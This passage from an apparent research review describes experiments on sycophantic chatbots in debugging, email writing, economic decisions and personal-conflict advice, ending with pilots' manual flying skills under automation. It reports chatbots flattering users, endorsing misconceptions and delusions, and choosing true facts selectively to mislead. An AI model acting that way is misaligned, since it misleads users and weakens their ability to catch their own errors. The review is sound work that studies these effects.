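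Dropout rates also differed between versions. If people who found the puzzle frustrating left more often when the examples contradicted their guesses, those who remained would be better than average at solving it. Dropout probably doesn't explain the success of the group shown random sequences. To bring that group's rate down to the agreeable chatbot's 11.8%, 1.5 people would have had to leave for every person counted, all of them unable to find the rule. But dropout could more easily explain the small differences among the other four versions.

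The puzzle is abstract and has low stakes, and anyone who sticks with a natural first guess is likely to get it wrong. Where people's first answers are usually right, confirming them may do little harm, and in some other tasks agreeable advice has even improved accuracy. The experiment also had no unassisted test at the end. A second puzzle in which participants proposed their own triples would have shown whether those who had used the confirming chatbot had become less inclined to look for counterexamples. Without that test, the low discovery rates may reflect only the examples people saw, with no decline in their reasoning.

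### Truthful chatbots and suspicious users

The Bayesian argument assumes that the user doesn't suspect the chatbot of selecting its evidence. In *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) simulated users who do suspect this. In each of 100 rounds, a simulated user gave an opinion on a yes-or-no question, and a chatbot drew two facts, each with a 60% chance of supporting the true answer. In an impartial reply, the chatbot reported one of the facts at random, while in a sycophantic reply it made whichever claim best supported the user's opinion, even if the claim was false. They ran 10,000 conversations for each level of sycophancy and counted how many users became at least 99% confident in the false answer.

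Unsuspecting users almost never did with an impartial chatbot, but half of them did when every reply was sycophantic. Even one sycophantic reply in ten raised the rate significantly.

Restricting the chatbot to true facts reduced the problem but did not eliminate it. When the user voices the false answer, each fact has a 40% chance of supporting it, so a truthful sycophant with two facts to choose from can back the false answer in 64% of rounds (1 − 0.6²). Each supporting fact multiplies an unsuspecting user's odds on the false answer by 1.5, so she reaches 99% confidence in it once she has heard twelve more facts for it than against it.

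Chandra and colleagues then simulated users who knew that the chatbot might be sycophantic and used its replies to estimate how often it was. These users were misled much less often. A chatbot that could invent facts still raised their rate of false certainty when between 10% and 50% of its replies were sycophantic. At higher levels, they noticed the pattern and stopped trusting it. A sycophantic chatbot that stated only true facts misled these users more often than one that invented facts. Chandra and colleagues think this is because selective truths are harder to tell apart from honest reporting.

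In the cockpit experiments, people became less watchful when an automated routine always behaved the same way, but constant flattery makes the simulated users more suspicious because they analyse every reply.

Real users may also need to find out when an assistant was wrong before they learn to distrust it. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), participants talked with assistants that had earlier been helpful or unhelpful and now argued for a wrong answer. When participants got no feedback on their answers, an assistant's past helpfulness did not affect how far they followed it. Without feedback, they agreed with unhelpful assistants in 48% of conversations, at least as often as with helpful ones.

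Chandra and colleagues argue that if an ideal reasoner can be misled, ordinary people can be too. But their simulated users hear only from the chatbot, whereas the analyst has colleagues, accounts and eventually the real claims costs. *Teacher Knows It Best* (2026) criticises earlier models for leaving out such outside influences. It also describes an extension by Gallacher in which the chatbot becomes more sycophantic as the user becomes more satisfied, which speeds up the drift towards false beliefs.

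Some evidence from real conversations suggests that chatbots and users influence each other. *The Dynamics of Delusion* (2026) analysed chat logs in which people expressed delusions, often that the chatbot was sentient. The chatbots endorsed delusions in 28.6% of their messages, and the people did so in 15.3% of theirs. A statistical model in which each side influenced the other fitted the logs significantly better than one in which the chatbot had no influence on the person. These were extreme cases, and we can't tell from the logs how often the same process makes someone overconfident about something ordinary, such as a growth rate.

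## Agreeable chatbots in debugging, writing and economic decisions

In the rule-finding task, the chatbot only supplied examples. Chatbots used for ordinary work also explain, calculate and suggest changes, and some of that may help users even if the chatbot flatters them. Three experiments tested agreeable chatbots on more realistic tasks, with different results. Students repairing machine-learning models did far worse with a sycophantic chatbot than with a more candid one. People revising emails did about equally well with either. In a set of economic decisions, an ordinary chatbot mostly gave arguments for people's first leanings but still moved people away from them.

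### Repairing machine-learning models

In *Invisible Saboteurs*, Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025) gave 24 undergraduates two programs that trained machine-learning models badly. One model predicted who earns a high income, and the other predicted wine quality. The researchers had planted four errors in each program. Each student had 10 to 15 minutes to repair each program, using a highly sycophantic chatbot for one and a less sycophantic chatbot for the other.

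The planted errors made the models worse without crashing the programs. In the income data, for example, one group outnumbered the other by ten to one. If low earners are the larger group, a model that labels everyone a low earner is right 91% of the time but mislabels every high earner. A student who checks only accuracy may not notice the problem.

Both chatbots ran on GPT-4.1. Before each reply, a separate model with access to the solutions identified the student's misconception and passed it to the chatbot. The less sycophantic chatbot had no further instructions and usually corrected the mistake, while the other was instructed to be sycophantic. The researchers tested both on 80 questions containing a misconception. An AI judge rated the less sycophantic chatbot more accurate on 68% of them and the highly sycophantic one more accurate on 23%. Students with the sycophantic chatbot therefore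 got less accurate information as well as more agreement.

Bo and colleagues scored the repaired models by F1, which is high when a model finds most of the true cases and raises few false alarms. On their scale, 0% is the original faulty model and 100% is a model with all four repairs. Students averaged 49% with the less sycophantic chatbot and 5% with the highly sycophantic one (P = 0.003). With so few students, the size of the gap is uncertain, plausibly anywhere from about 17 to 72 points. Some students with the highly sycophantic chatbot made the model worse.

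To measure misconceptions, the researchers had students rate 12 statements about each program before and after using the chatbot, from −100 (certain it is false) to 100 (certain it is true). One statement was that the code for loading the data contained a mistake. Reversing the sign of the ratings for false statements makes a positive score mean a correct belief, so the average score measures accuracy weighted by confidence. If a student rates a false statement 60 and a correction lowers her rating to 10, her score rises from −60 to −10. A count of correct beliefs would not change, because she still believes the statement.

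The weighted score improved significantly with the less sycophantic chatbot but not with the sycophantic one, mainly because students using the less sycophantic chatbot became less sure of things they had got wrong. The number of correct beliefs did not differ significantly between the two, so the clearest effect of sycophancy on students' beliefs was on calibration. Using a statistical model, the researchers estimated that sycophancy led to a loss of about 22 points for students who used chatbots less often and about 4 points for frequent users. Frequent users may have learned to question a chatbot's agreement, but subgroups of 24 students are too small to establish that.

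Students asked both chatbots similar questions and followed their advice about equally often. But with the sycophantic chatbot, 47% of their work consisted of acting on advice that confirmed a misconception, compared with 3% with the less sycophantic one. One student got code for an irrelevant repair, took this as a sign of being on the right track, and spent several more exchanges trying to make the code run. But another student dismissed a correct warning from the less sycophantic chatbot and later rated that chatbot unreliable because of it.

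The experiment probably exaggerates the difference between chatbots that people use. An ordinary chatbot has no list of its user's misconceptions, so even a candid one would often fail to correct them. Bo and colleagues also had students write down their suspicions first and encouraged them to raise these with the chatbot. In pilot sessions, students who just asked what was wrong with the code revealed little of what they believed, and the two chatbots then behaved alike. The insurance analyst might therefore get a more independent check by asking the chatbot to calculate the growth rate than by showing it her own figure and asking whether it looks right.

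An ordinary chatbot can also repeat a user's mistakes without being told to agree. In *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy*, a preliminary report, Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene (2026) had 60 people rank items by their usefulness for survival, discuss the ranking with GPT-4o and then submit a final version. The chatbot's advice contained about one more wrong item for every four in a person's first ranking. People whose errors reappeared in the advice had less accurate final rankings. Some of this may not be sycophancy, since people and the model may tend to misrank the same items.

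Koyuturk and colleagues then trained half the participants to leave their assumptions out of their prompts and to ask for criticism and evidence. The chatbot became much less likely to repeat a wrong item at the same place in the ranking, but it repeated wrong items somewhere in its advice about as often as before. The training did not significantly improve final accuracy.

### Feedback on emails

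The debugging students needed the chatbot to find errors they couldn't find themselves. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) gave 198 people the easier task of writing two emails, one to a shop that had sent the wrong headphones and one to a property manager about noisy neighbours. Participants drafted each email alone, got chatbot feedback on it at least twice, and revised it themselves.

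The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of four personas of the same model. The objective persona was told to put accuracy first and point out problems directly. The soft-sycophantic persona could raise concerns, but only gently and after some praise. The hard-sycophantic persona was told never to say the user was wrong. The baseline persona had no instructions about agreement.

Another AI model graded all the drafts from 0 to 5 without knowing which persona the writer had used. Scores rose by 0.34 points with the objective persona, 0.32 with the soft-sycophantic one, 0.29 with the baseline and 0.24 with the hard-sycophantic one. After adjustment for the first draft, the final scores did not differ significantly (P = 0.96). The experiment could still have missed a difference that mattered. The 95% confidence interval includes an advantage of up to 0.18 points for the objective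 persona over the baseline, more than half the average improvement of 0.3 points.

The personas may also have given more similar feedback than their names suggest. All four had further instructions that let the model point out problems with grammar, tone and completeness, so even the hard-sycophantic persona could mention that an email left out the delivery date. Most of the writers also needed little help, since 64% described their English as advanced.

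Even a precise quality score would be a poor measure of error detection. A writer who notices that she forgot to ask for a deadline can submit the same email as one who adds the request because the chatbot suggested it. The grading scale was designed for an English test, so it rewards clear and polite language. If someone had given the wrong delivery date, the grader would have had no way to know. To measure error detection, the researchers could have planted mistakes in a draft, such as a price that contradicts the order, and recorded whether the writer found them before the chatbot mentioned them.

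Naveed and Fain measured satisfaction in a separate experiment, in which 200 other people discussed three policy questions with the same personas. On a five-point scale, satisfaction averaged 3.76 with the objective persona and 4.41 with the baseline. People also found the objective persona less respectful than each of the others, and trusted it less than the baseline. But when a simulated user kept arguing for the wrong answer to a factual question, the objective persona was the most likely to end with the right one. It did so 82% of the time, compared with 60% for the baseline and 9% for the hard-sycophantic persona.

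The objective persona also had instructions to be brief and skip unnecessary praise, so people may have disliked its manner rather than its disagreement. A candid assistant with a warmer manner might have scored better. The two sycophantic personas did not get significantly higher ratings than the baseline.

### Thirty economic decisions

Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, ran a much larger experiment, and theirs included a condition without AI. About 1,500 Americans each made ten decisions from a set of 30, such as how much of $3 to give to a stranger, how to divide savings between an account and a fund, or how much tax someone owes. After reading each problem, they indicated which way they were leaning. For each decision, the experiment then randomly assigned them either to decide alone or to talk first for about three minutes with a chatbot, which was either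 an ordinary one or one told to make them feel confident in their leaning.

The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic. Of the arguments it raised, 62% supported the person's leaning, and it agreed more than it disagreed in all 30 tasks. For the more sycophantic version, the share was 77%. Conlon and Schwardmann also sent the standard opening messages to 54 other models, and all of them gave more supporting than opposing arguments.

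To test whether this pushed people further in the direction they already favoured, the researchers compared people who had leaned towards a high choice with people who had leaned towards a low one. Without a chatbot, the two groups' choices were 1.03 standard deviations apart on average. A conversation with the ordinary chatbot narrowed this gap by 0.22 standard deviations, or about a fifth. The more sycophantic chatbot narrowed it by only 0.03, which is indistinguishable from no effect.

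Conlon and Schwardmann asked 249 researchers to predict the result, and 82.3% expected the gap to grow. Only six predicted both that the ordinary chatbot would narrow the gap and that sycophancy would work in the opposite direction. Experts therefore seem to be poor at predicting how sycophancy affects decisions, and forecasts of its long-term effects on skill may be no better.

Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that a chatbot that mostly agrees with people could still move them the other way because opposing arguments are more likely to be new to them. Suppose someone leaning towards a large gift has thought of three reasons to give and none to refuse. If the chatbot offers three reasons for giving and two against, the first three may add nothing, while the other two give her something to reconsider. Mild flattery might also make her more willing to listen, or she may expect flattery from a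 chatbot and discount it. Across tasks, the share of supporting arguments predicted the shift in people's choices better than agreement did, and flattery predicted it least. This is consistent with the evidence from political conversations that one-sided facts change attitudes more than validation does.

Part of the overall effect of 0.22 may be an artefact. Three tasks offered only two options, so people who already favoured one could not move further towards it. When the researchers replaced those choices with people's stated certainty, the overall effect fell to 0.13. Random carelessness after a chat is an unlikely explanation for why the groups' answers moved closer together, because it would have made answers less accurate, and they became more accurate.

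That improvement is the result closest to error detection, since only seven of the 30 tasks had a correct answer. In those seven, the ordinary chatbot reduced people's errors by 0.12 standard deviations (P < 0.05), roughly the difference between the 50th and 55th percentiles. In the other 23, people who moved away from their first leaning, for example by giving a stranger less than they had planned, had not necessarily corrected a mistake.

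People also became more certain of their decisions, by 0.14 standard deviations in tasks with a correct answer and 0.12 in tasks without one. With the ordinary chatbot, some of the extra confidence was justified because accuracy also rose. The more sycophantic chatbot raised certainty more than the ordinary one and reduced errors less, although the difference in errors was not always significant. If that pattern is real, stronger sycophancy harms calibration even when people's answers are no worse than they would be without help.

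Participants rated the more sycophantic chatbot as slightly less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one. This result and the ratings Naveed and Fain collected suggest that ordinary chatbots already flatter about as much as people like. Companies would then have little reason to add more flattery, but a candid assistant might lose users.

### Who notices the sycophancy

Users could correct for flattery if they recognised it, but many apparently don't. After the debugging experiment, Bo and colleagues asked students whether the two chatbots had differed. Of the 24 students, 12 noticed no difference, five mentioned something else, such as formatting or the depth of explanations, and only seven described a difference in agreeableness. Some students blamed themselves for the sycophantic chatbot's poor help, thinking they had asked it uninformed questions. On average, students rated the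 two chatbots as equally helpful and reliable, although they sensed that their models had improved less with the sycophantic one. *AI Chatbots and Trust* (Schneier, 2026) reports that people also found sycophantic and objective replies equally neutral when the chatbots gave personal advice.

Users may notice a flattering tone more easily than a change of position. Sun (2025), in *Be Friendly, Not Friends*, varied the two separately with 224 people. Participants trusted a chatbot less when it complimented them and shifted its stance towards theirs, but more when it shifted its stance in a neutral tone. If this holds more widely, removing the compliments from an affirming assistant could make it harder to resist. An earlier experiment with 100 people, *Flattering to Deceive* (2024), found that trust fell after people used a model that agreed with false claims, so users do sometimes notice factual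 sycophancy too.

*User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana, 2026) examined how users recognised sycophancy, using posts and comments written in the second half of 2025 on a Reddit forum about ChatGPT. Some users compared the chatbot's answers with other sources, and others saw it reverse its answer when they rephrased a question. One user running a start-up proposed deliberately flawed business ideas, and the chatbot supported them all. The analyst could test her own assistant the same way, by giving it a memo with a wrong base year. The posts can't show how common such checks are, because people who never notice sycophancy have no reason to write about it.

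### Learning to discount a poor adviser

A user who doesn't notice sycophancy in a single reply might still learn from experience that an assistant's approval means little. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* describes experiments in which people answered questions about science, logic and probability and then discussed five of them with an assistant. In the third experiment, the assistant was either right in all of the first four conversations or wrong in all of them. In the fifth conversation, it argued against a correct answer that the participant was very sure of.

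Participants who learned the correct answer after each conversation adjusted to the assistant's record. The assistant with a good record talked 67% of them out of their correct answer, while the one with a bad record persuaded 21%. Without feedback, an assistant's record made no detectable difference. People apparently began with a good deal of trust and lost it only when they saw evidence of mistakes.

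Even with feedback, people did not fully adjust. In the first experiment, an assistant that had just been wrong four times still persuaded 61% of people on the last question, which they had been unsure about. In the second, which gave no feedback, people rated the unhelpful assistant as wrong more often than the helpful one but followed it just as readily.

These experiments varied how often the assistant was right, not how agreeable it was. Feedback may be less effective against an affirming assistant, because how often it is right depends on how often its user is right. In the earlier example, where 100 of the analyst's 1,000 figures are wrong, an assistant that approves everything is right 90% of the time, and the candid assistant, which misses only 10 of the wrong figures, is right 99% of the time. Both records look good, and the difference is obvious only among the 100 wrong figures,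 where the first assistant catches none and the second catches 90. Feedback would therefore help her most if it showed her which of her mistakes the assistant had approved.

### Why the results differ

| | Debugging | Emails | Economic decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 24 novices | 198 mostly proficient writers | About 1,500 adults |
| Main comparison | More or less sycophantic chatbot | Four personas | Ordinary or more sycophantic chatbot, or none |
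| What users showed the chatbot | Their suspicions about the errors | Their draft | Their leaning |
| Effect of more sycophancy | Much worse repairs | No detectable difference in quality | Less movement away from the leaning |

Much of the apparent disagreement comes from differences in the comparison groups. The economic experiment compared a moderately sycophantic chatbot with no chatbot, while the debugging experiment compared a sycophantic chatbot with a candid one. A sycophantic chatbot can be better than none and still much worse than a candid one. None of the three experiments had all the groups needed to separate the effects of assistance from those of affirmation.

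The experiments agree fairly well where they overlap. Strong sycophancy removed most of the chatbot's influence on economic choices, and students who debugged with a strongly sycophantic chatbot made almost no improvement to the faulty code. Students working alone might have fixed some of the errors, in which case the sycophantic chatbot hurt their performance.

The information that reached users also differed. In the economic decisions, 38% of the ordinary chatbot's arguments opposed the user's leaning. The sycophantic debugging chatbot endorsed misconceptions and supplied code that matched them. In Batista and Griffiths's rule-finding task, people got examples only from the chatbot, and an ordinary chatbot raised their confidence about as much as one told to confirm their guess. An agreeable assistant seems to do the most damage when it leaves out the fact that would expose a mistake.

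Expertise probably matters for the same reason, since someone who knows the subject can supply the missing fact. Most of the email writers could judge a suggestion about tone, but a novice who has never heard of unbalanced data can't tell that the chatbot should have mentioned it. Familiarity with chatbots may also help. In the economic experiment, people who used AI at least weekly moved further from their leanings than less frequent users did (P = 0.02), and frequent users in the debugging experiment seemed to suffer less from sycophancy. But frequent users may differ in other ways that explain these results.

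None of the three experiments reported how well people found new errors alone afterwards, but two collected data that could offer a first indication. In the economic experiment, participants made some decisions without a chatbot at random points, often after several conversations. Researchers could check whether these unaided answers were less accurate after sessions with the more sycophantic version. In the writing experiment, everyone drafted the second email alone after a session with one persona, and graders could count the omissions in those drafts. Each person had used the chatbot for only a few minutes by then, so the comparison could detect a quick change in how carefully people worked but not a slow loss of skill.

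## Affirming advice on personal conflicts, from one conversation to three weeks

The longest experiment with affirming assistants ran for three weeks and dealt with personal advice. People told a chatbot about, for example, a friendship they wanted to end or a favour they had refused, and the chatbot took their side, challenged them or stayed neutral.

Recognising one's own fault in a quarrel is a form of error detection. Suppose a colleague points out in a meeting that the insurance analyst's memo uses the wrong base year. The analyst snaps at him, and that evening she asks a chatbot whether she overreacted. If she did, she has to notice that mistake before she can apologise.

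### Fault without an answer key

The analogy with a faulty memo is weak because a quarrel has no definitive correct answer. A growth rate calculated from the wrong year is wrong whatever anyone thinks. Whether the analyst was unfair depends on what the colleague said, how he said it and what people in that office expect of each other, and the chatbot has only her account. Nobody can simply count it as an error if she ends the conversation feeling that she was in the right.

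Some researchers use a majority verdict in place of the missing answer key. Others measure only how the chatbot behaves. For *The Social Sycophancy Scale*, Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues (2026) had people read conversations and rate the chatbot on behaviors such as questioning the user's assumptions or flattering the user excessively. Ratings like these can identify a sycophantic chatbot, but they can't show that its user was wrong.

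Feeling in the right is also more like a criterion than sensitivity. Someone slow to admit fault will overlook more of her real faults but also make fewer needless apologies.

### How often chatbots take the user's side

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, compared 11 language models with people. They used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where writers ask whether they behaved badly, all by writers the community had judged to be in the wrong. On average, the models' replies said the writer was not in the wrong in 51% of cases. In an example quoted by The Decoder, someone asked about hanging rubbish on a tree in a park that had no bins. The top human reply explained that visitors were meant to take their rubbish home, while GPT-4o praised the writer's intention to clean up and called the lack of bins unfortunate.

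A model that answered at random would also have cleared about half of the writers, so the 51% does not prove bias by itself. *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (2026) compared seven models' independent judgments of conflicts from the same forum with the verdicts they gave when replying to the user. In their replies, all seven changed a guilty verdict to an innocent one significantly more often than the reverse.

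Cheng and colleagues also used 3,027 general requests for advice. Human advisers endorsed the person's action in 39% of their replies. The models' rate was reported as 48% higher, which seems to mean percentage points and would put it at about 87%. These rates exclude replies that took no explicit side, which left only 885 replies for a typical model, but counting the excluded replies in various ways gave the same pattern. The human replies came from professional columnists and popular Reddit comments, and the analyst's friends would probably be kinder to her than either group.

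Newer models may affirm less. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) analysed about 38,000 conversations in which people asked what they should do in their own lives. An automatic grader found sycophancy in 9% of them, and in 25% of those about relationships. Relationships made up 12% of all the conversations and about a third of the sycophantic ones. The rate was 18% when users pushed back against Claude and 9% when they didn't. Anthropic then trained its next models on invented relationship conversations with this kind of pushback. In a stress test, Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about half as often as Opus 4.6 on relationship questions.

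These rates are not comparable with the 51%, which covers only people whom a crowd had judged to be wrong. Anthropic's 9% covers everyone who asked for guidance, many of whom presumably deserved some agreement. The way people reach a model also matters, because a rate measured in the app may not hold for the developer interface. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) compared four models' replies through both. Cheng and colleagues had tested GPT-4o through the developer interface.

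### One conversation about a quarrel

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments on how affirmation affects people. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in one of four conflicts from the Reddit forum, in all of which the forum had blamed the writer and GPT-4o had not. Participants read a reply that either took their side or agreed with the forum, and wrote a message to the other person in the conflict. They then rated how right they thought they were and how willing they were to repair the relationship, for example by apologising.

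In the third experiment in the 2025 preprint by Cheng and colleagues, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their past in eight exchanges with a chatbot. The researchers recruited 1,713 people and screened out 881, mostly because those people couldn't recall a conflict very similar to any of four examples, such as excluding someone or making someone uncomfortable. The researchers had chosen ambiguous, fairly low-stakes examples, partly so that people's views of the conflict could still change.

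The table shows how the affirming reply or chatbot changed ratings on seven-point scales, compared with the critical one.

| | People | Feeling in the right | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, warm or neutral style | 804 | +2.07 | −1.34 |
| Imagined conflict, reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | +1.55 | −1.04 |
| Own conflict, live chat | 800 | +1.03 | −0.49 |

All six differences are statistically significant. Neither a warm, informal style nor telling people that a human had written the reply made a detectable difference to either rating. As in the experiments on rule-finding and politics, the content seems to have mattered more than the tone. The affirming replies were also less likely to mention the other person's point of view, and reading about it might have made someone reconsider.

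The messages to the other person are a less subjective measure. Among people who got the critical reply, 75% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who got the affirming one. These are hit rates if we treat the forum's verdict as correct. But nobody imagined a conflict in which they were blameless, so there is no false-alarm rate. Without one, we can't tell whether the critical reply helped people recognise a fault or made them readier to apologise for anything.

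Participants liked the affirming replies better, trusted them more and were more willing to use the same source again. Warning people about the sycophancy does not seem to solve the problem. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) repeated the live chat with 2,610 people, all of whom talked to the affirming chatbot. Some saw a banner throughout the chat warning that it might agree with them even when they were wrong. They trusted it slightly less than people who saw no banner, but they felt about as strongly that they were in the right and were no more willing to repair the relationship. A small benefit is still possible, because the confidence intervals include reductions of up to 0.2 standard deviations in feeling in the right, and the researchers had set 0.15 as the smallest effect worth finding.

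### What a critical comparison adds

In the live chat, the comparison chatbot was instructed to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable", whatever the user had done. It was therefore as indiscriminate as the affirming chatbot. The live chat also had no group without AI, and people rated themselves only after the conversation.

The difference of 1.03 points is therefore the sum of two effects:

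affirming − critical = (affirming − no AI) + (no AI − critical)

The reported percentages imply that people's average self-ratings were about 5.2 out of 7 with the affirming chatbot and 4.2 with the critic. That one-point difference could come entirely from affirmation raising the ratings, entirely from the critic lowering them, or from some mix of the two. We can't tell which from this experiment because it doesn't show how people would have rated themselves with no conversation at all.

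By the same arithmetic, people who read affirming replies in the two experiments with imagined conflicts averaged 5.3 and 5.1, almost the same as in the live chat. People who read critical replies averaged 3.3 and 3.6. So the effect was larger for imagined conflicts mainly because people who read critical replies gave lower ratings than in the live chat. Criticism may be easier to accept on someone else's behalf, but the conflicts also differed between the experiments, so this is only suggestive.

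A neutral chatbot is a hard remedy to build. Cheng and colleagues found that people often took "neutral" replies as quiet approval. If the analyst says she snapped at a colleague and the chatbot only suggests how to handle the next meeting, she may reasonably take the reply to mean she did nothing wrong. An affirming chatbot will look less harmful than it is when compared with one like this.

Steve Rathje's experiments on political opinions had a clearer comparison. In the first, PsyPost reports, a control group talked with the chatbot about owning cats and dogs, and participants rated their views before and after the conversation. According to *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, certainty rose after sycophantic conversations and fell after disagreeable ones, so the disagreeable chatbot's influence can't account for the whole gap between the two groups. People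 who talked with a sycophantic chatbot also rated themselves further above average on traits such as intelligence and empathy. This supports the prediction by Du and colleagues that praise inflates people's view of their own ability, at least for a few minutes.

In personal conflicts, the effect of sycophantic AI has so far been weaker when compared with neutral AI. *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports an additional experiment with 1,099 people. A single conversation with a sycophantic chatbot did not make participants blame the other person more, or consider that person's perspective less, than a conversation with a neutral one.

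This doesn't contradict Cheng and colleagues' findings, because both the outcomes and the comparisons differ. The analyst could decide that her outburst was justified without thinking any worse of her colleague. But the result does suggest that much of the one-point gap in the live chat may have come from the critic. Politics could also differ from private quarrels, because a chatbot can sway political views with one-sided facts, whereas in a quarrel the user supplies nearly all the facts.

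### Three weeks of personal advice

In their main experiment, Ibrahim and colleagues randomly assigned 1,364 American adults to a sycophantic AI, a neutral AI, a challenging AI or no AI. People in the AI groups had four conversations a week for three weeks, each with at least seven exchanges. They chose from a list of 16 topics, all about potentially unwise actions, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. The researchers picked these topics because uncritical approval of such actions could do real harm. The no-AI group only filled in surveys at the beginning and end.

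All three chatbots ran on GPT-4o. The model tends to affirm users without being told to, so the neutral chatbot wrote an ordinary reply and a second pass then removed any validating language. Conversations with the challenging one began with a hidden exchange in which a user asked it to point out contradictions and flaws in reasoning. None of the chatbots had any memory of earlier conversations.

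In the AI groups, 15.7% of people did not complete all 12 conversations, while 10% of the no-AI group did not complete both surveys. Ibrahim and colleagues report no significant difference in dropout between conditions, but their figures (χ² = 2.05, P = 0.36) fit a test of three groups, so it probably covered only the AI groups. Comparisons with the no-AI group would be less secure, but this hardly affects the main results, which compare the sycophantic AI with the neutral one. The table gives those differences as d, the gap between group averages in standard deviations (not the sensitivity measure d′).

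| Outcome, sycophantic AI compared with neutral AI | d | Significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Inclination to ask AI for advice, relative to friends and family | 0.19 higher | Yes |
| Satisfaction with social interactions | 0.20 lower | Yes |
| Time spent with other people | 0.03 lower | No |
| Feeling understood by other people | 0.08 lower | No |
| Intellectual humility | 0.01 higher | No |
| Rating oneself above the average person | 0.06 higher | No |
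| Rating oneself above people one knows | 0.11 higher | No (P = 0.08) |

The significant effects are small. Average satisfaction was 5.51 out of 7 with the sycophantic AI and 5.70 with the neutral one, so a typical person in the neutral group was more satisfied than about 58% of the sycophantic group. Because the no-AI group did not take the weekly surveys, we can't tell whether the sycophantic AI lowered satisfaction or the neutral one raised it. The shift towards asking AI for advice appeared early and persisted.

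People did not become more certain of their perspective over the three weeks either. Their certainty ratings after each conversation stayed flat or fell slightly. Ratings were higher with the sycophantic AI than with the challenging one, but no higher than with the neutral one. Comparing the sycophantic AI only with the challenging one would have made it look as if sycophancy makes people more certain.

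### Reading the unchanged scores

These null results are some evidence that affirming AI does not quickly inflate people's self-belief in general. With about 340 people in each group, the trial could probably have detected a change in intellectual humility of somewhat more than 0.15 standard deviations, but the estimated change was almost exactly zero. The topics gave affirmation plenty of opportunity to mislead people. The sycophantic AI's advice was more self-focused than the other chatbots', and people said they were more likely to act on it.

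But humility, certainty and satisfaction were all self-reported. A person who has stopped noticing her mistakes doesn't know it, so she has no reason to rate herself as less humble. The Turkish pupils who practised with the open chatbot did worse in their exam without realising that they had learned less. Likewise, the analyst could sincerely say that she is open to being wrong and still overlook a wrong base year.

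The trial did not test people's unassisted judgment, with seeded errors or otherwise. Researchers could have done this even for personal conflicts by asking people, before and after the three weeks, to judge written conflicts on which a large majority of outsiders agree, with the narrator at fault in half of them. They could then have used hits and false alarms to tell whether people had become less able to recognise fault or only less willing to call it out. Majority opinion would still be an imperfect answer key, and skill at judging strangers' conflicts might not carry over to one's own.

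The flat certainty ratings probably concern different problems, because people had a list of topics to choose from. They show that people were no surer about each new problem than about the last, but they can't show whether someone who returns to the same quarrel every evening becomes more convinced each time, especially with a chatbot that remembers what she said before. Twelve conversations are also far fewer than the analyst would have in a year of daily use, so a longer trial is needed to test whether longer exposure would change error detection.

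Affirming advice might instead weaken error detection indirectly, by keeping people away from those who would correct them. In another experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, 592 people discussed a personal situation with a sycophantic or neutral AI, then imagined talking about it with someone close to them. Those who had used the sycophantic AI expected to need more effort to be understood (d = 0.18) and felt more strongly that they had already talked about the situation enough (d = 0.26). When 500 other people tried all three kinds of chatbot without labels, 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one, mostly because they felt it understood them best or was easiest to talk to.

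If the analyst feels she has talked enough after one evening with the chatbot, she may never ask the friend who would have told her to apologise. The three-week trial found no drop in the time participants spent with others, but it did not measure how often others told them they were wrong.

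## Pilots' manual flying skills under automation

The trial of affirming advice lasted three weeks, whereas airline pilots have worked with automation for most of their careers and still have to fly without it when it fails. Like the colonoscopy software, cockpit automation doesn't praise its users, so evidence from pilots can show only the effects of disuse.

### What the automation takes over

In a modern airliner, a flight director calculates and shows the pilot the control movements needed to keep the aircraft on its route. The autopilot can make those movements itself, and the autothrottle adjusts engine power. A flight management computer does most of the navigation. Pilots enter the route before departure, and the computer calculates distances, times and fuel, tracks the aircraft's position and directs it from one waypoint to the next. Another system monitors the instruments and alerts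 the crew to failures.

With all of this automation switched on, pilots mostly supervise. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) gives examples of the checks left to them. When the computer sets a new course, the crew should compare it with the chart. When it calculates where to begin the descent, they should roughly calculate the point themselves.

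Flying without automation takes both hand-eye skills, such as scanning the instruments and moving the controls, and cognitive skills, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position, remembering the next step and recognising when an instrument has failed. These skills fade at different rates. In a 1971 experiment by Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer, pilots trained to proficiency and then stopped flying for four months. Their hand-eye skills held up well, but their cognitive skills deteriorated significantly. Casner and colleagues asked whether the same happens to pilots who fly all the time but leave much of the work to automation.

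### Sixteen pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator

The 16 volunteers all flew Boeing 747-400s for US airlines. They averaged about 17,800 flying hours, 73% of them in aircraft with a flight management computer. In the simulator, they flew an arrival on autopilot. They also flew an arrival, an approach and a missed approach (breaking off the landing and climbing away) by hand, once with the flight director and once with only the basic instruments. A copilot working for the researchers carried out tasks on request but gave no advice.

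The pilots' handling was mostly sound, although only two ever practised with both the autopilot and the flight director off. During the arrival, they strayed more than 10 knots from an assigned speed in 8% of cases on autopilot, 23% by hand with the flight director and 15% by hand without it, but these differences were not statistically significant. During the missed approach, they strayed from 38% of the assigned speeds with the flight director and 6% without it. This difference was significant, so removing more automation did not always make flying harder.

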